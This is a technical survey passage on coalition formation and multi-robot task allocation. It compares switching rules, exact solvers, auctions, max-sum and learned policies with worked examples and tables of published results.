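Switching can match this result but never beat it. An exchange would also reach 17 here, but exchanges can also stop below the best total. Suppose agent 1 scores 2 on A and 3 on B, agent 2 scores 2 on B and 3 on C, agent 3 scores 2 on C and 3 on A, and all other scores are 0. If each agent is on the task where it scores 2, the total is 6. Exchanging any two agents lowers their combined score from 4 to 3, and no single move helps. The Hungarian method would move all three agents and reach 9.

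*DISPATCH* (2025) notes that one-to-one assignment is a linear program with no integrality gap, so splitting agents between tasks can't raise the total. This also holds for a fairness objective that sums weighted logarithms of utilities, because with one agent per task, each weighted logarithm is a fixed score for an agent-task pair.

The problem is also easy if agents are interchangeable and each task has diminishing returns. *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments* (2020) describes a problem in which a planner gets the best total by placing agents one at a time, each on the task whose expected value rises most. With marginal payoffs, letting agents switch tasks also finds the best total in such cases. Once no agent can gain by moving, each adds at least as much as it would on any other task, so the assignment includes the largest gains available.

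### When the value depends on who works together

If a coalition's value can depend on its members in any way, finding the best allocation is NP-hard. Researchers often study a version without tasks, called coalition structure generation, where the goal is to divide the agents into coalitions with the highest total value. Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz (2021), in *Anytime Heuristic and Monte Carlo Methods for Large-Scale Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation*, show that the version with tasks is at least as hard, because any problem without tasks becomes one with tasks if the planner adds as many identical tasks as there are agents.

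NP-hardness applies when the values have a short description, such as a formula. A full table of values doubles in length with every extra agent, and for 30 agents and 10 tasks it has more than 10 billion entries. To give any guarantee for arbitrary values, a planner must read every entry, whatever algorithm it uses, because one unread entry could be worth more than everything else.

Forming coalitions first and then matching them to tasks can give a result arbitrarily far from the best one, even if both steps are optimal, as Präntare, Ragnemalm and Heintz point out in *An Algorithm for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Task Assignment*. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are worth 10 together on task A, and so are robots 3 and 4, but neither pair is worth anything on task B. Robots 1 and 3 are worth 9 on A, and robots 2 and 4 are worth 9 on B. A planner that values each pair by its best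 task forms the first two pairs, but only one of them can be assigned to A, so the total is 10 instead of 18. If the example is extended with more tasks and more pairs that are useful only on A, the ratio of the planner's total to the best total falls towards zero.

The same researchers solved both parts at once in a commercial strategy game, *Europa Universalis 4*, where computer players assign up to 8 agents to up to 35 regions. Over 13,922 problems, the exact solutions were worth on average 565 per cent more than those from the game developers' own method, a specialised random search. Because the comparison is with that one method, it doesn't measure how much utility would be lost by letting agents switch coalitions.

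### Central methods on a small instance

Three agents can work on tasks A, B and C. Task C is worth 2 to any group, and the table gives each group's value on A and B. The last column shows the most a group can earn if its members divide themselves between A and B.

| Group | On A | On B | Best division between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
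| 1, 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2, 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 8 | 14 |

The highest total utility is 14, with agents 2 and 3 on A and agent 1 on B. If agent 1 is on A, agent 2 on B and agent 3 on C, the total is 11, and moving one agent or swapping two does not raise it.

Dynamic programming builds the last column and reuses it. Präntare and Heintz (2021), in *Hybrid Dynamic Programming for Simultaneous Coalition Structure Generation and Assignment*, add one task at a time. For every group U, the method tries each subset S that could go to the new task and leaves the rest with the earlier tasks:

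best(U on A and B) = the largest value, over all S in U, of v(S on B) + v(U ∖ S on A)

For agents 1 and 2, the four options give 5, 7, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 5 = 8, so the entry is 9. When the method adds task C, it compares 14 with nobody on C, 2 + 9 = 11 with one agent there, 2 + 5 = 7 with two and 2 with all three. It doesn't have to recompute how the remaining agents should divide between A and B.

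At each step, an agent is either in S, in U but not in S, or outside U, which makes 3ⁿ cases for n agents. With m tasks, the work grows as m × 3ⁿ. For 18 agents and 8 tasks, that is about 3 billion steps, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible allocations.

Branch and bound avoids most of the search by ruling out whole families of allocations. Präntare, Ragnemalm and Heintz group allocations into families by how many agents work on each task. The upper limit for a family is the sum of the highest values that coalitions of those sizes can have. With two agents on A and one on B, the limit is 9 + 5 = 14. The solver searches this family first because it has the highest limit, and finds a total of 14 among its three allocations. The other nine families have limits of 11 or less, so the solver discards their 24 allocations without evaluating them. If many families have similar limits, it has to search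 far more of them.

An integer program has one variable for each pairing of a possible coalition with a task, set to 1 if the planner chooses that pairing and 0 if not, so the example has 21 variables. The solver maximises the total value of the chosen pairings, with each agent in exactly one chosen coalition and at most one coalition on each task. It usually starts by allowing fractional values, which gives an upper limit on the total, and then fixes variables to 0 or 1 until none are fractional.

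Unlike in one-to-one assignment, fractional coalitions can give a higher total than whole ones. In the earlier example, where one agent is worth 2, any pair 5 and all three 6, forming each pair at half weight gives 7.5, while the best total with whole coalitions is 7. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) notes that closing such gaps can take an exponentially large search. It also proves that approximate methods come close to the best total in polynomial time with high probability, but only when coalition values follow a simple random model.

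Greedy assignment takes the agents in some order and puts each on the task where it adds the most value. In the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1 goes to B and agents 2 and 3 go to A, for a total of 14. In the order 2, 1, 3, agent 2 goes to B, agent 1 to A and agent 3 to C, for a total of 11. If values are submodular and never fall when an agent joins, every order gives at least half the best total, as the analysis of seniority payments showed. The values in this example aren't submodular, because agent 3 adds 2 when it is alone on A but 6 when agent 2 is already there.

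Without submodularity, greedy assignment can do arbitrarily badly. Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz give an example where each coalition has a value of minus the square of its size, except that the whole team together has infinite value. Greedy assignment spreads the agents out to limit the losses, so it never forms the whole team.

### How many agents exact solvers can handle

Most of the progress on exact solvers concerns the version of the problem without tasks. Dynamic programming solves this version by finding the best way to split every coalition in two, starting with the smallest and ending with the whole team. Recent solvers skip some coalition sizes. With four agents, they need to examine only the splits of groups of four and groups of two, because these lead to every possible division.

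*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a solver called SMART, which runs two sets of sizes in parallel and adds branch and bound. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) goes further with SEFAR, which automatically chooses the number of parallel processes and the sizes for each. The table compares worst-case times in seconds, which don't depend on the coalition values, with those of an older method that examines most sizes.

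| Agents | Older dynamic programming | SMART's dynamic programming | SEFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 507 | 205 | – |
| 26 | 3,659 | 1,781 | – |
| 27 | 7,078 | 3,390 | – |

The older method runs as a single process, so some of the gain comes from using more processors. At the rate of growth in the table, SMART's dynamic programming would take about 15 to 25 hours for 30 agents. The number of agents that can be handled has grown slowly. *Anytime Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* had already cut the time for 27 agents to under 90 minutes in 2007, from about two months with the best earlier solver, although the new algorithm's running time depended on the coalition values.

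For assigning coalitions to tasks, Präntare and Heintz's hybrid algorithm combines branch and bound with stored results, so it doesn't solve the same subproblem twice. With 18 agents, 8 tasks and normally distributed values, it found the best allocation in about 3 seconds, while the commercial solver CPLEX took about 3 minutes. Their largest tests had 24 agents.

A planner can also stop before it finds the best allocation. On a scale from 0 for the worst allocation to 100 for the best, the hybrid reached 95 in under 10 milliseconds and 99 in about 0.9 seconds with 13 agents and 14 tasks. For 25 agents without tasks, *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) reports reaching 90 per cent of the best total in about a tenth of the time needed to find the best, for the hardest kind of values tested.

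Beyond 30 to 40 agents, planners have to use approximate methods. SALDAE, the solver from *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*, can handle thousands of agents. In tests with 4 to 20 agents and exponentially distributed values, it found the best division in 91 per cent of runs within the time an exact solver needed. Two earlier large-scale methods did so in 7 and 5 per cent. For large teams, nobody can compute the best total, so the researchers could only compare each method's total with that of agents working alone.

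### Starting from a matching and then switching

Some methods combine the easy central problem with join and leave rules. In *Distributed Hedonic Coalition Formation for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Dutta, Ufimtsev and colleagues (2021) first match robots to tasks to form initial coalitions. The robots then coordinate asynchronously and can change teams until the allocation is Nash-stable. In most test cases this earned more than an existing technique, by up to 23 per cent. That comparison doesn't measure how far the result is from the best allocation.

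In *Scalable hedonic coalition formation for task allocation with heterogeneous robots*, Czarnecki and Dutta (2021) give each robot a utility that rises with each of its skills that the task still needs, falls slightly with each skill that would go unused, and is higher for nearby tasks. The method took 1.57 seconds for 2,000 robots and 400 tasks. In its best result, it reached 94 per cent of the optimal total utility.

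A team that follows the marginal order can't end below the matching's total, but a matching uses only what each agent is worth alone. In the three-agent example, the best matching puts agent 1 on A, agent 2 on B and agent 3 on C. Its total is 11, which is where the switch rule stops. Neither step uses the 9 that agents 2 and 3 could earn together on A. The approach suits teams in which one well-chosen robot per task provides most of the value.

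### How close switching comes to the best total

Präntare, Appelgren and Heintz tested the switch rule under the marginal order, though they call it a hill climb and run it on one computer. The program starts with a random allocation and goes through the agents in random order, each making its best move. When no agent moves, it restarts from another random allocation and keeps the best result.

With 15 agents and 5 tasks, switching with many restarts reached about 98 per cent of the best total within 2 seconds on the hardest kind of problem tested. It found good allocations faster than the exact solver of the time. But the figure is for the best of those restarts, and a team of robots usually settles only once. The tests also used independent random values for each coalition on each task, so a coalition's value was no help in predicting the value of the same coalition with one more member.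 Real tasks have much more structure, which can make switching easier, as with diminishing returns, or harder, as when a task needs a particular team.

With 1,000 agents and 50 tasks, the hill climb's result depended heavily on how the random values were distributed. When they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, no total could exceed 50, and the hill climb reached about 49.5 within a second. When they were normally distributed, and so had no upper limit, it reached about 65, or 58 per cent of the estimated best total of 112.5. That estimate is the total that only one allocation would be expected to reach. The true best total is unlikely to be much higher but could be lower, so 58 per cent is a cautious figure.

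Starting from a greedy assignment gave the same 65 within a few milliseconds instead of about 25 seconds. Simulated annealing, which like log-linear learning sometimes accepts a worse allocation, fell further behind as teams grew.

Pusalkar and Adams (2026), in *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation*, tested switching on up to 10,000 simulated robots. In their method, robots with the same capabilities choose one leader at random, and the leaders assign the others to tasks in batches. A leader changes its assignments only if doing so raises a potential that measures how well the tasks' needs are met. Every mission had enough robots for all its tasks at once, so the best total was known without a search.

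The method reached the best total in every setting except the one with 1,000 robots, ten tasks and two capabilities per robot. There it averaged 89.5 per cent of the best total, and its worst run reached 63 per cent. The method commits both of a robot's capabilities to one task, even if the task needs only one. These missions leave out a hard part of allocation, deciding which tasks to abandon when there are too few robots.

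The next table collects the comparisons of switching with a computed optimum, a strong solver or another limit on the best total.

| Test | Agents and tasks | Value function | Share of the best total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Präntare and colleagues | 15 and 5 | Random for each coalition and task | About 98% or more, with restarts | 2 s |
| Präntare and colleagues | 1,000 and 50 | Random, uniform | About 99% | 1 s |
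| Präntare and colleagues | 1,000 and 50 | Random, normal | About 58% of an estimate | 25 s |
| Jang and colleagues | 12 and 3 | Shared reward minus travel | Near 100% in almost every case | – |
| Czarnecki and Dutta | – | Matching skills and distance | Up to 94% | – |
| Pusalkar and Adams | 1,000 and 10 | Full value once a task has all it needs | 89.5% on average, 63% at worst | Under 1 s |
| Pusalkar and Adams | 10,000 and 5,000 | Full value once a task has all it needs | 100% | 24.5 hours |
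| Ahmadoun and colleagues | 5–100 and 2–20 | Score with strict requirements | 71–93% of a central solver | Up to 18 min |
| Hasan | 4, no tasks | Accuracy of trained models | 100% in five cases | – |
| Hasan, accuracy worth less | 4, no tasks | Accuracy of trained models | At most 96%, 82% and 77% in three cases | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 150 and 50 | Best score per skill, shared budget | At most 93% | Under 11 s |

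The rows describe different problems, so they are not a ranking of the methods. Several methods also allow more than single moves. Ahmadoun and colleagues and Yang and colleagues include exchanges, and Pusalkar and Adams move robots in batches. The 24.5 hours is the time one computer needed to simulate all the leaders.

Saad and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues did not measure this in their tests. There also seems to be no published test that lets a team with marginal payoffs settle once, without restarts or exchanges, on realistic tasks that need particular teams, and compares its total with the best total from an exact solver. Such a test is feasible, since exact solvers handle 18 agents and 8 tasks in seconds.

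### What a planner needs and what it gains

For 18 agents and 8 tasks, an exact planner needs about 2.1 million coalition values. An agent that follows the marginal order needs at most two values per task on its turn, or 16 here. This difference matters a great deal if somebody has to measure the values or if each agent knows only its own part, but it matters little if the planner already has a formula for them.

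The planner also has to receive information from every agent and send each one an assignment. An agent that loses its link to the planner either has no task or continues with an old one. Switching coalitions requires links too, but agents can pass news of a move from neighbour to neighbour, as in the method of Jang and colleagues.

Exact planning takes too long when conditions change quickly. In simulations by Saad and colleagues with about 25 players and fast-moving data sources, the average coalition lasted about 42 seconds. SMART's dynamic programming takes 427 seconds for 25 agents in the worst case, so most coalitions would have changed long before the plan was ready. A planner that stopped early could still send out a good allocation in time.

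With up to about 20 agents, known values and dependable links, exact planning takes seconds and can be worthwhile. In the three-agent example, it raises the total from 11 to 14. The gain is largest when tasks need particular teams, because that is when moving one agent at a time gets stuck below the best total. For a thousand agents, a planner would probably also use greedy assignment and switching, but unlike the team, it could discard a poor result and start again before any robot had moved.

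## Comparison with auctions and other distributed methods

A team without a central planner can use auctions instead of join and leave rules. Agents bid for tasks, and the best bid wins. The agents can also use max-sum, in which they exchange estimates of what each choice would be worth to the whole team, or follow a policy learned in training.

| Method | What an agent sends | Who decides | Can an agent leave later? | Tasks that need several agents |
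|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rule | Its choice, often with its copy of the whole allocation | The agent that moves | Yes, when it prefers another coalition | Possible, but single moves may never bring the team together |
| Contract net | A bid | The agent that announced the task | Only if that agent ends the contract | Only if the announcer splits the job |
| Bundle algorithm | The highest bids it knows of and who made them | The highest bidder wins | Only when another agent outbids it | Not in the standard version |
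| Auctions for teams | Wages and bids for groups | Programs acting for tasks and robots | Only in auctions with rising wages | Yes |
| Max-sum | What each of its options would be worth elsewhere | Each agent, once the messages settle | Yes, when the messages change | Yes, with much more computation |
| Learned policy | Often nothing | Each agent's trained network | Yes | Possible, if the training succeeds |

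### The contract net

Reid Smith published the contract net protocol in 1980, and Yang and colleagues trace today's market-based methods back to it. An agent with a task to hand out acts as its manager:

1. The manager announces the task and a deadline for bids.
2. Each agent that could do the task works out how well it would do it and sends a bid.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder.
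4. The winner does the work and reports back. It can also become a manager itself and announce parts of the task to others.

The result depends on the order in which tasks are announced. In the earlier example with totals of 11 and 17, agent 1 has the higher score on both tasks. If A is announced first, agent 1 wins it and agent 2 gets B, for a total of 11. If B is announced first, agent 1 wins it with a bid of 8 and agent 2 gets A, for a total of 17.

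In *GRAPE-S*, a study of coalition formation in large groups of robots, Diehl and Adams (2023) point out that auctions of this kind can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose agent 1 would earn 2 on task A and 100 on task B, while agent 2 would earn 1 on A and can't do B. If A is auctioned first, agent 1 wins it and nobody can bid for B, so the team earns 2 instead of 101. Under the marginal order, agent 1 would leave A for B, and agent 2 would then take A.

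### The bundle algorithm

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, describe an auction with no manager. Each agent builds a bundle, which is a list of tasks it intends to do, and records the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it. In an earlier thesis on the method, Brunet (2008), in *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, explains that the agents reach agreement on the assignment itself, without first having to agree on the facts about their surroundings. The consensus-based bundle algorithm repeats these steps:

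1. The agent adds the task that would raise its own score most, provided that its bid beats the highest one it knows of. It continues until its bundle is full or it can't win anything else.
2. It exchanges its records of bids and bidders with its neighbours.
3. For each task, it keeps the higher bid, using time stamps to discard old information.
4. If another agent has outbid it, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it had based the later bids on doing the lost task as well.

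Whitten, Johnson and colleagues note that nearby agents need the most communication to settle conflicts, while agents far apart are less likely to choose the same tasks.

Choi and colleagues prove that if returns diminish, meaning that a task adds no more to a longer bundle than to a shorter one, the agents reach a conflict-free assignment with at least half the best possible total. The argument is simplest when bundles have no length limit and an extra task never lowers an agent's score. The result is then the same as if each round went to the highest bid from any agent on any task. Let gⱼ be the winning bid for task j, so the total U is the sum of these bids.

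Suppose the best assignment gives task j to some other agent. When j was assigned, that agent could have gained at most gⱼ from it. Its bundle can only have grown since then, so j would still add at most gⱼ. If every agent added its tasks from the best assignment to its final bundle, the total would rise by at most the sum of all gⱼ, which is U, so the best total is at most 2U.

### What auctions can guarantee

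Yang and colleagues write that without a central controller, it is difficult for market-based methods to guarantee in theory that individual decisions benefit the whole system. The bundle algorithm is a counterexample when returns diminish as an agent adds tasks to its bundle, but it gives each task to only one agent. In the problem Yang and colleagues study, several agents share a task, and returns diminish as more agents join it.

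An auction can also give a guarantee there. Suppose each idle agent bids its marginal contribution to the task where it would add most, and the highest bid wins each round. Each award raises total utility by the winning bid. This is a greedy assignment, so the earlier guarantee of at least half the best total utility applies. That guarantee covers the rewards in Yang and colleagues' model unless the budget restricts an agent.

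The shared budget makes a guarantee difficult. Suppose the team can spend 10. One agent would earn 10 at a cost of 10, while ten others would each earn 5 on their own tasks at a cost of 1. Accepting the highest bid uses up the whole budget, and the team earns 10 instead of 50. Switching can get stuck in the same way, since exchanging that agent for one of the others would lower the total from 10 to 5. Yang and colleagues did not include an auction in their experiments, so their results don't show which approach does better under a budget.

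### Max-sum

Max-sum represents the problem as a graph that links each agent to every task it could do. For each task, one agent does the calculations. Agents and tasks exchange numbers along the links until each agent knows how high the team's total utility could be under each of its choices.

Suppose task A is worth 10 if agents 1 and 2 both do it and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 could instead earn 1 on task B, and agent 2 could earn 1 on task C. If they start on B and C, neither moves under the marginal order, and the total stays at 2. Max-sum works as follows:

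1. Each agent reports to A that it could earn 1 elsewhere.
2. The calculation for A finds that if agent 1 comes, the best result is 10, with agent 2 there too. If agent 1 stays away, the best result is 1, from agent 2 working on C. Agent 1 receives these two numbers.
3. Agent 1 adds its own earnings elsewhere. Choosing A gives 10 + 0 = 10, and choosing B gives 1 + 1 = 2, so it chooses A. Agent 2 does the same calculation and also chooses A.

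If the graph has no loops, the sums 10 and 2 are exactly the best totals the whole team can reach with agent 1 on A and on B, respectively. But two agents that can both do the same two tasks form a loop, and messages may then count the same value repeatedly and never converge. Damping, which averages each new message with the previous one, is a common remedy but doesn't guarantee convergence.

For each task, max-sum also has to evaluate every combination of agents that could do it. With 20 such agents there are about a million combinations, so max-sum suits teams in which only a few agents can reach each task. It also has to run again when conditions change. *Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2021) addresses a type of problem in which agents travel between tasks that have deadlines, so coalitions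 have to form repeatedly.

### Learned policies

Robots can also learn how to choose tasks. Each robot uses a neural network to choose actions based on what it observes, and training in simulated missions adjusts the networks to increase the team's reward. During a real mission, a robot only has to run its network, which takes little time. But training doesn't normally guarantee that the robots will settle on an assignment or that total utility will be near the maximum.

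*AssemblyGrid v1* (2026) is a benchmark in which simulated factory robots must form temporary coalitions to make products. It tests three learning methods. IPPO trains each robot separately, MAPPO adds an evaluator that has more information during training, and QMIX learns a value for each robot's actions and combines these into one value for the team.

In simple control cases, coalitions of every tested size formed within one time step in all 20 trials, so the simulation itself allows robots to team up easily. The learned policies had more trouble. IPPO and MAPPO made many more failed attempts to form coalitions in the medium scenario than in the easy or hard one, and QMIX rarely succeeded in any scenario.

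QMIX may do badly because the way it combines the robots' values assumes that each robot's best action doesn't depend on what the others do at the same moment. But in the max-sum example, agent 1 should choose A if agent 2 does and B otherwise.

### GRAPE-S against auctions for teams

Diehl and Adams (2023), in *The Viability of Domain Constrained Coalition Formation for Robotic Collectives*, simulated three auction and hedonic game algorithms and found that for some mixes of robots, none was suitable. GRAPE, Jang and colleagues' framework, was fast but assumed that all robots provide the same service. The later study therefore introduced GRAPE-S, for robots that can provide several services, such as searching buildings or keeping watch from the air. Each robot provides one service on one task, and the team earns a task's value only if the coalition provides every service the task needs.

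If a task needs r robots for a service and c robots are providing it, each of them has the payoff

e^(1 − c/r)

If a task needs four robots, the payoff is 2.12 for the first to join, falls to 1 when the fourth joins, and would fall to 0.78 with a fifth. Robots therefore go to the tasks with the greatest shortage.

The payoff ignores a task's value, so a robot that switches tasks can lower total utility. A robot that completes a task worth 50 has a payoff of 1. It would get 2.12 as the first of four robots on a task worth 5, so it leaves, and total utility falls by 50 until another robot replaces it. Diehl and Adams consider the payoff reasonable when there are enough robots for every task. But if ten robots face two tasks that each need ten, worth 50 and 1, they split five and five and complete neither. Diehl and Adams's general formula lets an engineer weight the payoffs by task value, and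 all ten would then choose the task worth 50.

Diehl and Adams compared GRAPE-S with two auctions that sell groups of robots. In the simultaneous descending auction (SDA), each robot's wage starts just above the value of the most valuable task and falls in steps. A program acting for each task hires robots with the right services once their wages total no more than its bid. In RACHNA, wages rise instead, and one task's program can hire robots away from another's by paying more. Diehl and Adams used a version with smaller wage steps because the original can't assemble large coalitions for tasks of modest value.

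Bidding for a whole group avoids a weakness of letting agents switch tasks one at a time. In the earlier example, where task A is worth 10 to a pair and task B is worth 1 per agent, single moves leave two agents stuck on B, but a descending auction can assign both to A when the wage falls to 5. The auction can still miss the best allocation. If B were worth 6 to a single agent, the auction would assign one agent to B at a wage of 6, before the wage reached 5, and the total would be 6 instead of 10.

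The first tests ran on one workstation and simulated up to 1,000 robots with instant, perfect communication. Each method ran on 800 random problems, with up to ten types of service and one to five services per robot. The score was the combined value of the completed tasks as a percentage of the value of all tasks. Every problem had exactly enough robots to complete all its tasks, so the best possible score was always 100.

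| Method | Lowest score | Longest times with 1,000 robots | Highest total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE-S | 89.7% | 12 minutes | Over 10 GB |
| SDA | 99.9% | 20–30 minutes | Over 650 MB |
| RACHNA, smaller steps | 100% | Over 2 hours | Over 27.5 GB |

A variant called Pair-GRAPE-S reached 100 per cent in every trial. Once no robot prefers to move, an idle robot looks for a working robot that could fill a gap on another task and takes over its job, freeing it to move there. This also fixes a problem that the variant creates by limiting each coalition to the number of robots its task needs.

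Suppose robot 1 can lift or sense and robot 2 can only lift, while task A needs one robot to lift and task B needs one to sense. If robot 1 is lifting on A, it gains nothing by moving to B. In GRAPE-S, robot 2 joins A because even a superfluous robot gets a payoff of 0.37. This lowers robot 1's payoff to 0.37 too, so it moves to B. With the limit, robot 2 stays idle until the extra step lets it replace robot 1.

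Diehl and Adams then gave each robot its own processor core on a computing cluster, where messages took time to arrive and could get lost. These tests had 100 or 500 robots and a limit of one hour. GRAPE-S finished all 500 trials within 4 minutes 22 seconds and reached the best total in 495 of them. The auction struggled:

| Robots and tasks | SDA running time | SDA lowest score | GRAPE-S lowest score |
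|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 | Under 5 minutes | 63.4% | 100% |
| 100 and 50 | 35–57 minutes | 93.5% | 98.8% |
| 500 and 5 | Slightly faster than GRAPE-S | 64.2% | 100% |
| 500 and 50 | From 25 minutes to over an hour | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| 500 and 250 | Never finished | 0.8% | 99.3% |

SDA's typical score was still about 100 per cent in every setting except the last, where it fell to 3 to 5 per cent. Some of its lowest scores come from trials that ran out of time, but others come from auctions that finished. Diehl and Adams suspect lost or delayed messages, since bidders need current prices and one robot can end up with two tasks. They also suggest that larger wage steps would make the auction faster but its results somewhat worse. They didn't test this.

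With 500 robots, GRAPE-S sent roughly 50 to 120 GB in total, while the auction always stayed under 500 MB. On a shared radio channel that carries 10 megabits per second, 50 GB would take about 11 hours to send and 500 MB less than 7 minutes. The 4-minute result therefore depends on a much faster network than robots are likely to have after a disaster. Part of the GRAPE-S traffic comes from robots that act on outdated information and have to decide again.

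### LN-GRAPE-S

Pusalkar and Adams reduce the traffic with LN-GRAPE-S, in which only the leaders of groups of identical robots negotiate. If there are ten capabilities and each robot has two, there are 45 possible pairs, so 45 leaders can decide for 10,000 robots.

The baseline was GRAPE-S. Pusalkar and Adams also tested LeaderGRAPE-S, in which a leader for each capability runs GRAPE-S among its followers. Solution quality was again the share of the total task value that the team earned. The table gives average results for 10,000 robots with two capabilities each.

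| Tasks | GRAPE-S | LeaderGRAPE-S | LN-GRAPE-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 h, 3,341 MB | 57 min, 960 MB | 49 s, 0.58 MB |
| 1,000 | 43 h, 4,888 MB | 5.9 h, 960 MB | 1.9 h, 3.66 MB |
| 5,000 | 107 h, 5,706 MB | 8.7 h, 960 MB | 24.5 h, 6.50 MB |

Pusalkar and Adams report that LN-GRAPE-S is on average 29 times faster than GRAPE-S and sends 825 times less data. The speedup varied widely between settings. It was only 1.4-fold with 1,000 robots, 500 tasks and two capabilities per robot, but more than 1,000-fold with 10,000 robots, 100 tasks and one capability per robot. The 6.5 MB figure is the average for only the hardest setting, in the last row of the table. LN-GRAPE-S is slower than LeaderGRAPE-S in that setting because each task needs only about two robots, so leaders can't assign many at once.

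Pusalkar and Adams simulated each collective on a single workstation with instant communication, and they ran the baseline on a different workstation model from LN-GRAPE-S. Real robots would share the computation. If it divided evenly, the 107 hours for GRAPE-S would come to about 39 seconds for each of 10,000 robots, and the 24.5 hours for LN-GRAPE-S to about 33 minutes for each of 45 leaders. This estimate ignores the time needed to send messages, but it suggests that LN-GRAPE-S could lose its speed advantage on a fast network. Pusalkar and Adams plan to test all three methods in a distributed setting.

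The traffic figures are also uncertain. Only one leader's change is kept each round, and each change serves one task, so 5,000 tasks need at least 5,000 rounds. If 45 leaders each broadcast once per round, a total of 6.5 MB allows at most 29 bytes per broadcast. That is enough to announce one change, but not to send a leader's whole record of what every task has received, as the published algorithm requires. The figure for the GRAPE-S baseline also seems too low. Pusalkar and Adams list 24 MB for 1,000 robots, where Diehl and Adams measured about 3,000 MB. The 825-fold saving may therefore be a fair measure of how many fewer messages the leaders send, but their total traffic could be much higher than 6.5 MB.

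### Recovering from lost agents and tasks

When an agent joins a team that has settled under GRAPE, the team settles again after at most as many moves as it has agents. To test larger changes, Jang and colleagues started with 160 agents that had settled on 10 tasks, then removed or added up to half of the agents or tasks. They ran 100 simulations of each change on a sparse network, where agents had to relay messages.

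The number of extra moves stayed on the order of the number of agents. If 80 agents joined one at a time, the theoretical limit would be 161 + 162 + … + 240 = 16,040 moves. Adding more agents led to more moves, but the number of moves showed no clear trend when agents were lost. A departure makes one coalition smaller and therefore more attractive, so only some of the remaining agents would move there. Removing tasks caused more moves than adding them, since every agent on a lost task has to find another.

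Jang and colleagues measured how quickly the agents settled but not the total utility afterwards. The guarantee of at least half the best possible total utility still applies if its conditions hold, because it doesn't depend on how the team reached a stable allocation. The simulation also removed agents cleanly. In a real swarm, a robot that failed without warning would remain in the other robots' copies of the allocation, making its old coalition look larger than it is until somebody deleted the robot's entry.

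In another test, up to 80 per cent of the agents, chosen at random at each time step, could neither decide nor communicate. The number of moves and the calculated lower bound on total utility stayed about the same, but the team took longer to settle. Those agents could come back at a later step, so the test shows that GRAPE can cope with interruptions but is only weak evidence about how it copes with losing agents permanently.

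LN-GRAPE-S depends more on individual robots. With 10,000 robots and 45 leaders, a leader that fails leaves about 220 followers without anyone to assign them. Pusalkar and Adams leave leader failures to future work. Pusalkar (2026), in *Scalable Coalition Formation for Extremely Large Collectives*, proposes a way to rearrange coalitions after robot failures or new tasks. Leaders would rank their followers by how disruptive moving them would be, considering the priority of each follower's current task, whether the follower can interrupt it, which other tasks depend on it, and how far the follower is from the new task. The leaders would then negotiate how many followers each should release.

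Auctions need rules for failures too. In a contract net, the manager can announce a task again if the winner doesn't report back. In the bundle algorithm, a failed robot's winning bids stay in the other agents' records, so its tasks remain undone unless another agent can outbid it or the team cancels those bids. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends the algorithm to agents that communicate at different times while conditions change. SDA and RACHNA have a program for each service that tracks the wages of all robots offering it, so if one of these programs fails, all hiring for its service could stop.

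## When agents do not know what a coalition is worth

Switching and bidding both depend on the values agents supply, and most of the proofs assume each agent can compute its marginal contribution exactly. In practice, a drone has to estimate how useful its pictures will be, and a language model has to estimate how much its help would improve an answer.

### How much error a switch can tolerate

Suppose an agent's marginal contribution is b in its coalition C and would be a in coalition D, so that moving changes total utility by a − b. If its estimates of the two, â and b̂, are off by at most e_D and e_C, then

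ΔU = a − b ≥ (â − b̂) − (e_D + e_C)

A switch will raise total utility if the estimated gain, â − b̂, exceeds the combined error. If the estimated gain is smaller, the switch may lower total utility, but by less than the combined error.

The errors can add up because each marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values. In the two-site example, agent 1 is alone on B, where it adds 4, and would add 0 on A. If its estimates of coalition values can be off by up to 1.5, then at worst it values the pair on A at 11.5, agent 2 alone on A at 8.5 and itself on B at 2.5. It then expects to add 3 on A and only 2.5 on B, so it moves, and the total falls from 14 to 10.

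An engineer can prevent this by having agents move only if the estimated gain exceeds a margin h that is at least as large as the combined error. Every switch then raises the total, so the switching still ends. The cost is that an agent may pass up a true gain of up to 2h. With diminishing returns and values that never fall when an agent joins, the earlier proof of the half guarantee gives

U(Π*) ≤ 2U(Π) + 2nh

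so the final total is at least half the best total minus nh. For ten agents and a margin of 0.1, that is half the best total minus 1.

Without a margin, an agent may switch back and forth indefinitely if its estimates change each time it looks. If all agents use the same wrong table of values, each switch raises the estimated total, so they eventually stop, but possibly at a worse allocation than the one they started from.

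Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error, but slowly. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, for estimates of Shapley values from randomly drawn joining orders. The same inequality applies to independent noisy measurements of one marginal contribution. If each lies between −R and R, the average of K measurements is off by δ or more with probability at most

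2e^(−Kδ²/(2R²))

With R = 10, an agent needs 738 measurements to be 95 per cent sure that its error is below 1, and about 2,950 to be equally sure that it is below 0.5. Few teams can try out a coalition that often before deciding who should join it.

### Calling language models at a price

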